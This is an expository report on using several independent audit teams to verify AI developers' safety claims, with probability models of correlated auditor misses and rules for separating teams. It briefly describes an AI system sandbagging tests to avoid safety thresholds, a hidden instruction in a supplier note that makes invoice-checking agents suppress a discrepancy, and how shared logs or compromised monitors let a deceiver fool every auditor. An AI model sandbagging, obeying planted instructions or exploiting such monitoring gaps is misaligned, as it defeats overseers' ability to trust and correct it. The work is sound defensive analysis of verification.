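# Independent audits by several separate teams as a defence against correlated failure in AI verification

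## What AI audits check and how they can fail together

In an AI audit, an outside party gathers evidence about an AI developer or system and reports whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true. Developers keep most details of their most capable systems confidential, so without audits, users, insurers and governments must rely mostly on what the companies publish. An audit can miss a fault, and appointing several auditors helps only to the extent that they miss different faults. Auditors who run the same software, hire the same specialists or read the same records tend to miss the same ones.

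Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a stronger arrangement for the highest of their four levels of assurance. Several independently selected audit teams with "no shared dependencies" would check the same company, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and specialists would try to defeat the verification mechanisms themselves. In January 2026 they considered this level infeasible, but thought it might become feasible in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Some parts have precedents, since companies have long paid outsiders to break into their computer systems and food regulators take random samples along the supply chain. Using several teams that share nothing to check one AI company has no comparable history, and no published trial of the whole arrangement appears to exist.

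### What auditors verify, and for whom

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, the speaker complains that some people treat auditing, evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as synonyms, while others use each term for a different activity. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or describes a property, such as how well a model finds holes in software, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true, such as a developer's report of how much computing power it used to train a model. The auditee is the party under examination, which may be a company, a state, a facility or an AI system.

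Much of what auditors verify is what a company claims about itself. A developer may claim, for example, that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, that thieves cannot easily copy the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), or that a committee approves each release. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from a US government agency, includes among the questions an audit should answer whether the processes, controls and performance of the system are as claimed.

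Auditors can also check the scores that developers publish after testing their own models for dangerous abilities. With enough access, an auditor can rerun a sample of the tests, look for unfavourable results that the company left out, and check that the tested model is the one customers use. This last check needs care because a developer can change a system's behaviour without changing the model, for instance by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool.

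Large computing clusters raise a harder problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the use of thousands of AI chips over several months into declared and undeclared use. For declared use, the operator reports which models, data and code it ran, and the verifier checks that the reports are accurate and that the models have the required properties. The verifier also has to establish that there is no undeclared use. In a known data centre, the verifier can use power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, subtract what the declared work should have needed, and ask about the remainder. A hidden data centre has to be found before anyone can take these measurements. Small acts can matter as much as large ones. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a person who carries model weights out of a data centre on a USB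 stick.

In a company audit, the auditor is usually a specialist firm or non-profit under contract to the developer being audited. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release. Developers take part voluntarily. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the practice in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and some also depended on the companies for funding.

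*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which states that are party to an agreement can assess each other's compliance. A state acting as Prover tries to show that it is complying, and a state acting as Verifier draws conclusions from all the information it can get. Under some agreements, each state is both. Satellite images and espionage require no cooperation from the Prover, but they reveal little about what a data centre computes, so checking compliance with rules on computation requires the Prover's help. The auditor might be a rival government, an international body or a private organisation that both sides accept. Brundage and colleagues see a place for private organisations because competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access.

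Company audits already take place in a limited form. Verification of rules on data-centre computing is much further off. Harack and colleagues rated it as impossible in 2025 but possible after five years of serious effort. Cankaya proposes one design for rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many mechanisms would work for both companies and states. However, a company that obstructs its auditors may face a court or lose customers, whereas a state that cheats controls the territory, the police and quite possibly the staff whom inspectors want to interview.

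### Correlated failure

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to write malicious software. Three audit teams from separate firms check the claim using the same test program, which sends the model several hundred dangerous requests and counts any reply containing the word "sorry" as a refusal. Often the model apologises and then writes the malicious code anyway. The program counts those replies as refusals, so all three teams approve the model, and the developer can show three favourable reports based on the same faulty measurement.

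Now suppose the teams use separate programs and make unrelated mistakes. One tests an out-of-date version of the model, another misreads a column of results, and the last runs out of time before the most difficult requests. All of them have done poor work, but a fault that one team misses may well appear in another team's results, and when the reports disagree, somebody has a reason to look again. With the shared program, the reports agree, and a reader can easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

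The first case is a correlated failure, in which two or more checks miss the same fault more often than independent checks would. It is also a common-mode failure, because it has a single shared cause. The program is a shared dependency, which means anything two audit teams both rely on, such as a funder, a contractor, an AI model or a set of records.

Real tools have blind spots of this sort. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite measurements from a service that watches public web addresses for changes. It recorded 298 pages whose content had changed between two observations. A checker that compared only page lengths would have missed 294 of them, because their byte counts were unchanged. These figures illustrate how one design choice in a tool can determine what all its users miss, but they don't give a failure rate for AI audits,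 because nobody was auditing an AI company.

Teams with different tools can still fail together if they read the same evidence. The same service excluded 82 addresses because its reading might have been incomplete, and 74 of them had returned exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A cryptographic signature can prove that nobody has altered such a record since it was signed, but the record covers only the part that the instrument read. Any number of teams could confirm the signature and draw the same wrong conclusion about the full content.

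Audits can also fail together because of which systems they examine. AI companies run many systems at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that is right about the flagship system but overlooks a riskier one. If the company decides which system the auditors see, every team may overlook the same riskier one.

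Removing all of these dependencies would still leave some correlation, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that reviewers with no component in common miss the same difficult cases. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), on assurance for software that AI agents write, cites an older experiment in which separately developed programs failed in correlated ways. Separation can reduce how often every audit team misses the same fault, but it cannot be expected to eliminate such misses.

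### Separate teams, surprise visits and attacks on the checks

In practice, "no shared dependencies" means separate selection, tooling and staffing. Different parties choose the teams, so that no single party, above all the auditee, can fill every place with auditors inclined to the same lenient verdict. The teams use separate test programs, AI models and instruments, so that a bug or blind spot in one team's tools does not affect the other teams' results. No employee or subcontractor works for two teams, so one specialist's misjudgement or loyalty to the auditee cannot influence two verdicts.

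Existing rules on independence do not reliably secure all of this. Under IEEE Std 1012, a standard for checking software, checkers should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they license the same AI model. Separately owned audit firms could also easily hire the same biologist. Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to bring in subcontractors for specialised subjects such as biosecurity, and they describe the pool of technical experts as small.

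Audit teams can more easily avoid sharing staff or software than evidence, since most evidence comes from the auditee. Baker and colleagues address this with six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. Independent layers are different from independent audit teams, since one team could misjudge the evidence from all six layers and several teams could all rely on the same layer.

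An unannounced inspection is a visit or check whose time or target the auditee cannot predict. If a company knows that auditors will arrive on Monday, it can restore a disabled safeguard on Sunday, and even ten separate teams would then find it in place. A surprise visit is more likely to show how the company normally operates, and the possibility of one gives the company a reason to stay compliant between visits. However, inspectors who walk into a data centre can count the machines but cannot tell what the machines are computing without instruments or logs.

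Those instruments and logs may themselves be weak. Adversarial testing is an authorised attempt to defeat a verification mechanism so that its owners can find and repair such weaknesses. It differs from red teaming an AI model, which looks for weaknesses in the model itself. In hardware attestation, for example, a chip supplies cryptographically signed evidence about its identity and configuration. If an attacker can extract the signing key, forged statements will satisfy every audit team that trusts the signature, no matter how many teams there are or how carefully they work. Testers who try to steal the key before the auditee has a chance to could expose the weakness.

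Research on AI verification has been slow to take up red teaming. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* listed red-teaming exercises for verification regimes as future work. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed red teaming as an open challenge and noted that many of the technologies they described had not yet been built or stress-tested.

### Honest error and deliberate deception

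All these safeguards work differently when the auditee is trying to hide something. Brundage and colleagues borrow a distinction from financial auditing between error, which is an unintentional mistake, and fraud, which is intentional deception. A company makes an error if it misconfigures a safety filter and reports in good faith that the filter works, but it commits fraud if it switches the filter on for the auditors and off again afterwards. The lighter audits in their scheme can catch some errors but are less likely to detect fraud.

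An unintentional fault does not change in response to an audit or to the auditors' choice of tools, and the auditee will usually help to trace it once somebody raises the question. Separate teams are useful here because each new method gives another chance of finding the fault.

A deceptive auditee can study the auditors' methods and timetable and put the violation where all the auditors are weak, so a shared dependency becomes a target. To deceive three teams that rely on one log, the auditee has to falsify only that log, whereas records from three separate instruments would force it to falsify all three and keep them consistent. Adding auditors does not by itself force this extra work. At the second-highest level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, several accredited auditors examine the company over a period of years, but they are still not expected to catch extremely sophisticated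 deception that involves compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties.

An AI system can deceive auditors even when the company's staff cooperate fully. Brundage and colleagues warn of sandbagging, in which a system deliberately underperforms on a test and so avoids triggering a safety threshold. The developer may then pass the misleading score to auditors in good faith.

Evidence about honest mistakes is therefore a weaker guide to deliberate deception, and vice versa. An experiment in which programmers make ordinary mistakes can measure how often separate teams overlook the same thing, but not how well those teams would do against someone who had planned around them. A successful break-in to a monitoring device shows that deception is possible, but not how often honest mistakes happen. Probability theory applies best to honest mistakes, where a miss can reasonably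 be treated as a chance event. Against a deceiver, the chance of a miss depends on what the deceiver knows about the check.

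## The probability that several auditors miss the same fault

If two checks fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. Harack and colleagues use this rule to recommend "parallel verification", in which a verifier runs several mechanisms side by side and a cheating state has to defeat all of them. In their illustration, a state with a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another has a 1% chance of getting past both (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). They say the calculation holds only if the strengths and weaknesses of the two mechanisms are independent.

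The benefit of using two mechanisms depends almost entirely on their failing independently. Suppose both read the same log, the state has a 5% chance of falsifying the log, and the stricter mechanism has no other weakness. Whenever the state gets past the stricter mechanism, it also gets past the weaker one. Its chance of defeating both is therefore 5%, the same as its chance of defeating the stricter one alone, so the weaker mechanism adds no protection.

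### Correcting the product rule

Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere between these two cases. Statisticians describe the position with a correlation, written here as r. It is 0 if a miss by one auditor gives no information about whether the other will miss, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. If auditor A misses a fault with probability pA and auditor B with probability pB, the chance of a joint miss, as Ghanem and Al-Bander set it out for AI auditors, is

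P(both miss) = pA·pB + r·√( pA(1 − pA) · pB(1 − pB) )

The first term is the product rule. The second is the covariance, which measures how far the two misses tend to occur together.

If two checks have a 20% and a 5% chance of missing a fault, both will miss it 1% of the time when their failures are independent. A correlation of 0.2 adds 0.2 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.7 percentage points, which raises the joint chance to about 2.7%. The joint chance cannot exceed 5%, because both checks cannot fail more often than the better one does. It reaches 5% at a correlation of about 0.46, which is therefore the highest correlation possible with these two failure rates.

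For two auditors who each miss a fault with the same probability p, the formula simplifies to p² + r·p(1 − p). If each misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% when r is 0, 2.8% when r is 0.2, 5.5% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 1. Dividing by p gives the share of the first team's missed faults that the second team also misses, which is more useful to anyone hiring a second team to catch them. At r = 0.2, that share is 28%, although the second team misses only 10% of faults in general.

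The better the auditors, the larger the factor by which a given correlation raises the chance that they miss the same fault. Two teams that each miss 1% of faults will both miss about one fault in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but about 21 in 10,000 if their misses have a correlation of r = 0.2. The product rule is therefore proportionally least accurate for good auditors, which is where people most want to use it to claim that several checks add up to near-certainty.

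### The effective number of auditors

The same correlation limits what a larger panel can add. Let n auditors look for the same fault, and record a 1 for each auditor who misses it and a 0 for each who finds it. The average of these numbers is the share of the panel that missed the fault. If the auditors are independent, the variance of that average is p(1 − p)/n, so it shrinks steadily as the panel grows. If every pair of auditors has correlation r, the variance is larger:

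p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The effective number of auditors is the number of fully independent auditors that would give as much information as the correlated group. Setting the two variances equal gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, whose answers tend to resemble each other.

At a correlation of r = 0.2, three auditors are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, five to 2.8 and ten to 3.6. As the number of auditors grows, the equivalent number of independent ones approaches 1/r, so a panel at r = 0.2 can never be equivalent to more than five. At r = 0.5 the limit is two. Lowering the correlation can therefore help more than adding auditors. Ten auditors at r = 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, more than any number of auditors at r = 0.2.

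The formula treats every pair of auditors as equally correlated, although two teams that share a subcontractor are presumably more correlated with each other than with a third team that does not use it. It also measures the information in an average, not the chance that every auditor misses the same fault. Two panels with the same effective number can have very different chances of a joint miss, depending on why their members are correlated.

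### Shared components and the beta factor

Engineers who install backup pumps and duplicate control circuits often use a beta factor to measure how much failure comes from shared causes. For audits, it is the share of one team's misses that come from a cause common to the other teams. If a team misses 10% of faults and its beta factor is 0.4, then 4% of all faults are ones that every team misses for the same reason.

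Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites sparse hardware data in which beta factors ranged from 0.07 to 0.4. He also repeats a calculation for a system of three components that works as long as two of them do. If the components failed independently, each could fail 1.8% of the time and the system would still fail less than once in a thousand demands. With realistic common causes, each component has to fail less than about 0.5% of the time to meet the same target.

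Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this approach to AI auditors in a common-shock model. Their example is an AI agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders, and a second AI that checks the agent's work. The two may share a language model, software tools, safety filters or a hosting service. Each shared component has some probability of making both of them miss a given fault. If the probabilities are γ₁, γ₂ and so on, the chance that at least one shared cause operates is

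γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…

If none of them operates, each checker can still miss the fault on its own account, with probability q. It follows that

P(one checker misses) = γ + (1 − γ)q

P(all k checkers miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The beta factor is γ divided by the first of these probabilities.

The same algebra applies to human audit teams that share components. Suppose several teams use a test program that hides 3% of faults from all its users, and a set of company records that hides 2%. Then γ is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 4.9%. If each team also overlooks 5% of the remaining faults, one team misses 9.7% of all faults, two teams both miss 5.2%, and three all miss 5.0%. A hundred teams would still all miss 4.9%, because qᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows but γ does not change. In the two-team case, replacing one team with an equally good team that uses a different program and different records, and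 is otherwise independent, would cut the share of faults both miss from 5.2% to 0.9%.

More training would not lower the floor either. If each team halved its own oversights from 5% to 2.5%, a single team would miss 7.3% of faults instead of 9.7%, but the full panel would still miss 4.9%. The beta factor would rise from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Littlewood raises the same worry about engineering, where people often treat the beta factor as a constant. Making single components more reliable may not reduce common faults, though he found little hard evidence either way.

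### What the common-shock model gives in numbers

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to a case where each AI misses 10% of faults. They assign a beta factor to each of four degrees of sharing between the auditing AI and the AI it checks.

| What the auditing AI shares with the AI it checks | Assumed beta factor | Chance that both miss, with one auditor | Floor, with any number of such auditors |
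|---|---|---|---|
| The same model version, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Tools, filters or hosting, but a different model version | 0.70 | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| At most a cloud service; model and tools come from another vendor | 0.46 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| No AI model or other learned component; fixed rules handle the checks that allow it | 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Panels come close to these floors with only three or four auditors. One auditor with another vendor's model (4.9%) does better than any number of auditors that share the original AI's tools (7.0%). If two checkers were fully independent, 1% of faults would get past both. Even the arrangement in the last row does not reach that level with only one auditor.

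The study then estimates how many of the faults that the first AI missed would reach the audit report. This depends on whether the second AI finds the fault, whether the logs contain any trace of it, and whether the people in charge report it. In one case, an internal audit team uses a second AI from the same model family and reads the provider's ordinary logs. The second AI catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and the study assumes that the team reports 60% of those, so 5.9% of the missed faults reach the report. That figure covers only the two kinds of fault that ordinary logs can reveal. For the other two, in which an operator rewrites the log or the two AIs collude, none reach the report because the logs contain no trace of them.

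An outside firm that uses another vendor's model, rule-based checks and tamper-evident records does far better, surfacing at least 77.3% of the missed faults in every category. The study also separates the effect of using outsiders from the effect of using different tools. An outside firm that runs the same model family as the AI under audit surfaces only 8.9% of the missed faults in its worst category, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with a different model and similarly strong records surfaces 51.6%. If these values are roughly right, hiring new auditors and giving them the same tools is a poor use of an audit budget.

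But Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values rather than measuring them, and they state that the percentages are consequences of the model, not expected detection rates for any real system. When they varied the two assumptions behind the 5.9%, it ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the rule-based checks bring no benefit on faults that the rules don't cover. The large gap between the two arrangements remained after these changes, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. The study also leaves out anything that human auditors might find themselves, because people in the model only report, or fail to report, what the AI finds.

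The 0.46 in the table has some basis in data from a panel of nine AI judges, which together provided about as much information as two independent judges would. That implies a correlation of about 0.44. But those judges were rating text, and nobody has shown that AI auditors looking for faults would have the same correlation. An international safety standard for electronics gives expected beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse designs, at most about a tenth of 0.46.

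The height of the floor is uncertain for a more basic reason, which Taiko Toeda raised after replicating the study. Data on pairs of auditors show how often two miss the same fault, but not whether there are faults that every auditor would miss. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44. In the common-shock model, two auditors both miss 4.94% of faults, three all miss 4.65% and nine all miss 4.64%, so the floor is about 4.64%. If instead faults range smoothly from easy to hard and none is impossible to find, two auditors still both miss 4.94%, but three all miss 3.20% and nine all miss 0.94%, and the figure keeps falling towards zero as more auditors are added.

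Both panels of nine have an effective number of two, yet one misses about five times as many faults as the other. The true floor could therefore lie anywhere from zero up to the value in the common-shock model. Only experiments with three or more auditors could tell the two cases apart, and even then a small floor would be hard to distinguish from none.

### Faults that are hard for everyone

The common-shock model gives a correlation of zero once the auditors share no components, but such auditors can still miss the same fault because some faults are hard for anyone to find. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied this problem in systems that run several programs at once, each written by a different team to the same specification, and adopt the majority answer. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently,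 as worn-out machine parts roughly do.

Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who might have written a given program. For each input, they defined the "intensity" as the share of that population whose programs would get the answer wrong. In an audit, faults take the place of inputs and audit teams take the place of programs. The difficulty of a fault, d, is then the share of possible audit teams that would miss it.

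Now hire two teams separately and at random, with no shared staff, tools or contact. For any particular fault they are independent, and both miss it with probability d². But nobody knows in advance which fault the company has, so the overall chance of a joint miss is the average of d² over all faults. By a standard identity,

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The product rule omits the variance term, which is zero when every fault is equally hard to find and positive otherwise. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately chosen programs fail independently only if difficulty is constant, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

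A small example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose audit teams test an AI model by sending it requests. Ninety per cent of its possible faults show up in ordinary replies, and a team misses each of these easy faults with probability 0.05. The other 10% appear only in rare conditions, for instance after the model has worked on one task for many hours, and a team misses each of these hard faults with probability 0.55. A single team misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10% of all faults. Two teams both miss

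0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

This is more than three times the 1% given by the product rule, although the teams have nothing in common.

When one team misses a fault, that is evidence that the fault is hard to find. Before any team has looked, the chance that the company's fault is a hard one is 10%. After one team has missed it, the chance is 55%. The second team therefore faces a more difficult search, and it misses 32.5% of the faults that the first team missed.

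Extra teams still help in this example, but less than the product rule predicts. The share of faults that every team misses is 1.7% with three teams, 0.9% with four and 0.5% with five. If the teams were independent, it would fall below 1% with the third team and to 0.001% with the fifth. Eckhardt and Lee considered a similar case, in which each program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the whole system's chance of failure below one in a billion. With a spread of difficulty that they considered reasonable, it took seventeen. No more than 10% of programmers got any given input wrong in that case, so even moderate differences in difficulty can invalidate a calculation based on independence.

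They also found that adding programs can make a system worse. If the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote goes wrong more often as voters are added. Hard faults in the audit example are of this kind, because 55% of teams miss them. If a regulator declared a fault only when most of the teams had found it, three teams would let 6.4% of faults through, five would let through 6.0% and seven 6.1%. With more teams, the figure would climb towards 10%, because the teams that missed a hard fault would almost always outnumber those that found it. If one team's finding were enough to trigger an investigation, three teams would let only 1.7% through, but there would be more false alarms.

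Shared working conditions can make several auditors miss the same fault, even when the fault itself is not hard to find. Littlewood describes an earlier model by Hughes, in which two similar pumps back each other up in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh for any pump of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, a short deadline, a company that answers questions slowly or a model that few people know how to test could make every audit team perform badly at once, even if the teams were chosen with great care.

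The theory describes averages over all the teams that one might have hired, so any two actual teams may do better or worse. Two teams might happen to have no blind spots in common, and would then never miss the same fault. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the difficulty of each input is practically impossible to estimate in advance, because doing so would require many separately written programs. They conclude that if two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, nobody can assume that they will fail together once in a million, and that the pair must be tested to establish that figure.

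Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without failure before anyone can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand demands. The same arithmetic applies to seeded faults, which are defects planted, with permission, to measure whether auditors find them. To be 99% confident that no more than 1% of faults are missed by both of two teams, an organiser would have to plant about 460 faults, and at least one team would have to find each of them. The planted faults would also have to be as hard to find as real ones, or the result would overstate the teams' ability to find real faults.

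The average of 3.25% does not apply to a deceptive auditee that knows which faults are hard for testers. It will choose one of those faults, and two separately hired testing teams will both miss it with probability 0.55², or about 30%. The worst category therefore matters more than the average against deliberate concealment, and hiring a second team of the same type lowers the chance of a miss in that category comparatively little.

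### Methods with different strengths

A fault that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately work in different ways. In place of a single difficulty for each fault there are now two: dA, the chance that a team using method A misses it, and dB, the chance that a team using method B does. The two teams both miss a given fault with probability dA × dB, and averaging over all faults gives

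P(both miss) = (average of dA) × (average of dB) + covariance of dA and dB

Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's result, a covariance can be negative. This happens when faults that are unusually hard for method A tend to be unusually easy for method B, and the two teams then miss the same fault less often than independent teams would.

In the running example, method A is sending requests to the model. Let method B be an examination of the developer's training data, code and internal logs. Suppose a records team misses about 10.6% of the easy faults, since many of them leave little trace on paper, but only 5% of the faults that are hard for testers. It misses 10% of faults overall, so it is no better than a testing team. One team of each kind both miss

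0.9 × 0.05 × 0.106 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.75%

Two testing teams both missed 3.25% of faults. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed 1%. The improvement is even larger against a company that deliberately hides the kind of fault that testers find hard. Its chance of getting such a fault past both teams is now 0.55 × 0.05, or just under 3%, instead of 30%.

Pairing different methods can help even when both struggle with the same faults. A third method might also find the hard faults difficult, but less so than testing does, missing 8% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones, again for an overall miss rate of 10%. Paired with a testing team, its joint miss rate would be 1.9%, which is worse than independence but well below 3.25%. Littlewood and colleagues expect most real pairs of methods to be like this, with difficulties that differ but are still somewhat positively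 correlated. They report one negative correlation, which Littlewood and Miller calculated from an experiment with planted errors, and describe that case as rather contrived. Better-than-independent performance is therefore a theoretical possibility that nobody should include in a safety claim without measuring it.

In this example, two records teams would do nearly as well as a mixed pair. They would both miss about 1.03% of faults, because the records method is not very bad at finding any category of fault. A regulator who knew this could hire two records teams and lose little, but usually nobody knows beforehand which method has the serious blind spot. If the regulator picked one method by tossing a coin and gave it to both teams, the expected joint miss would be halfway between 3.25% and 1.03%, or about 2.1%. Using one team of each kind gives 0.75% without any need to guess. In general,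 the joint miss of a mixed pair can never exceed the average of the joint misses of the two matching pairs, so the case for mixing methods is strongest when the regulator knows least about them.

Littlewood and colleagues explain that Littlewood and Miller reached a similar result for larger groups. If five teams use three equally good methods and only one team needs to succeed, it is better to divide the teams two, two and one among the methods than three, one and one. They found no simple rule for systems in which two out of three must succeed, and mixing methods sometimes makes a majority vote less reliable. So a regulator who adopts varied methods should not also require a majority of the teams to agree before acting.

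A team that uses a different method can also be too weak to help. Suppose the second team misses 40% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones. It still finds hard faults better than a testing team does, but if it is paired with a testing team, 3.45% of all faults escape both, slightly more than with two testing teams. An inexperienced audit firm with an unusual approach could easily be in this position. Littlewood and colleagues add that people seldom know the strengths of the available methods in enough detail to make this trade-off well, and that they usually know about the mistakes people make rather than how often those mistakes cause failures in use.

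Harack and colleagues recommend a similar approach, "compound verification", in which each mechanism covers a known weakness of another. For example, confidential computing relies on secrets built into a chip to protect data and show what software is running, but an attacker with physical access may be able to extract those secrets. Physically monitoring the chip from the factory through installation and use makes such an attack harder. This monitoring is useful here because it doesn't depend on the chip's secrets.

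An organisation that appoints AI auditors needs more than separate firms, staff and tools. If every team sends the model similar requests under similar conditions, all of them find the same faults difficult, and the variance term remains in full. Before adding another testing team, the organisation could ask which faults the existing teams would probably all miss, and whether someone who reads the logs, interviews the staff or measures the power use would find them more easily. It can answer this without an exact beta factor, which nobody has yet measured for AI auditors, but at least one team must be competent at finding the faults that the others find hard.

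## What proposals and laws keep separate

An auditor can be independent of the company it audits and still share dependencies with that company's other auditors. Existing rules deal mostly with independence from the company, restricting what an auditor may own, how a client may pay it, and sometimes how soon a former employee may audit an old employer. Correlated failure also depends on what the auditors have in common with each other, which few proposals mention. Brundage and colleagues require "no shared dependencies" between teams at their highest level of assurance, but their description of that level does not list what the teams may not share. Making that list requires asking how a mistake or a pressure could affect two teams at once.

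### Who appoints and pays each team

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose one it expects to be lenient. The usual safeguard is a rule that the fee must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support such a rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract, or its access to the developer's systems, if its report is unfavourable. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. The next section describes a trial in Gujarat, India, that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors.

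Hiring more firms does not remove the pressure to please the developer. If a developer hires three firms and each hopes to be hired again, all three may play down the same embarrassing finding without speaking to one another. Under separate selection, a regulator, an insurer and a group of large customers might each appoint one team. Even this fails if they all choose from a shortlist the developer drew up.

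To check for this, an outsider needs to trace money and authority. Ghanem and Al-Bander's audit protocol includes a "principal graph", a diagram of who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party. A third party can compare it with contracts, payment records and conflict-of-interest declarations. If the diagram covered several teams, it would also show whether two of them answer to the same person.

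The payment records should cover more than the audit fee, since a firm might audit a developer for an insurer and earn far more by advising the same developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep auditing apart from consulting and to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often see a risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that the threshold for their auditors may have to be higher. Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, and sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was.

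### Which tools each team uses

Ghanem and Al-Bander's invoice-checking example shows how a fault can spread between AI systems that share components. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the AI agent obeys it and fails to report a discrepancy. A second agent built on the same family of models reads the same note and is likely to obey it too. Two human audit teams that both rely on such an agent would have the same problem, even if they had no contact with each other.

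An outsider can look for overlaps by comparing inventories of each team's models and software. The inventories have to record what was actually running during the audit, because product names can mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety-filter package that vendors shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, components are treated as shared if either side withholds this information.

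Simple programs with fixed rules, or people who repeat a check by hand, avoid the weaknesses of a shared AI model. They can still give wrong results because of a fault in how the data reaches them, such as a connector that cuts off long files. The person who wrote the rules and the person who set up the audited system may also have misunderstood the same specification.

Auditing teams may have to share tools to keep a developer's information confidential. Developers are unlikely to send model weights to several outside firms, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, use monitored devices or run their tests in a secure environment. If every team uses the same environment, one fault in it can affect all their results, and a dishonest developer could use it to show them all the same altered model. Brundage and colleagues want these environments to stop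 the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such framework, PySyft, with secure hardware that protects both sides' information, but only on small systems that were not in production.

### Who works for each team

If two audit firms hire the same biologist as a subcontractor, her mistakes and loyalties can affect both reports. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards mainly against divided loyalty. Staff who move between a developer and an audit firm would observe a cooling-off period, lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose theirs. The proposal allows exceptions because many of the best-qualified people hold shares in AI companies. For instance, a recent employee could join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. This might be reasonable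 for one audit team, but with several teams it would place people with close ties to the company in the specialist jobs that two teams are most likely to give to the same person.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, and cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results. To find out whether two teams share staff, an outsider would need the names of everyone who worked on each audit, including subcontractors, and their employment histories and financial interests. A public register of affiliations could provide some of this information.

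### What the teams still have in common

Audit teams appointed by different bodies, with separate tools and staff, may still get all their evidence from the company they audit, so they need something to compare with the company's account. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking random samples of logs, comparing public with private documents, accounting for the company's computing power and paying rewards to whistleblowers. They also recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

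A common standard can make every team overlook a risk that its authors left out. But it also lets another auditor repeat the work and helps readers compare companies. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process for these reasons, but they also want auditors to choose their own measurements and keep some unstructured red teaming. This seems a sensible compromise for several teams, provided that the standard fixes the claim under test and lets the teams test it in different ways.

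Funding raises a similar difficulty. If the whole industry paid into one fund, auditors would no longer depend on the company they are checking, but they would all depend on whoever manages the fund. If the fund ran short, every team might drop the same expensive test.

People who learned their work in the same few laboratories may also share habits that would not show up in payment records or software inventories. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports on a February 2026 workshop held by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed independent verifiers. Panellists observed that evaluators typically test a system on a handful of prompts, whereas real failures can emerge in conversations of hundreds of turns. If every team has learned to test this way, they will all miss those failures. An outsider could discover this only by comparing the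 teams' test plans before the work begins.

### Grades of independence

Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading it from 0 to 3 on three separate scales, covering who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the auditee, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's AI | Who could alter the evidence |
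|---|---|---|---|
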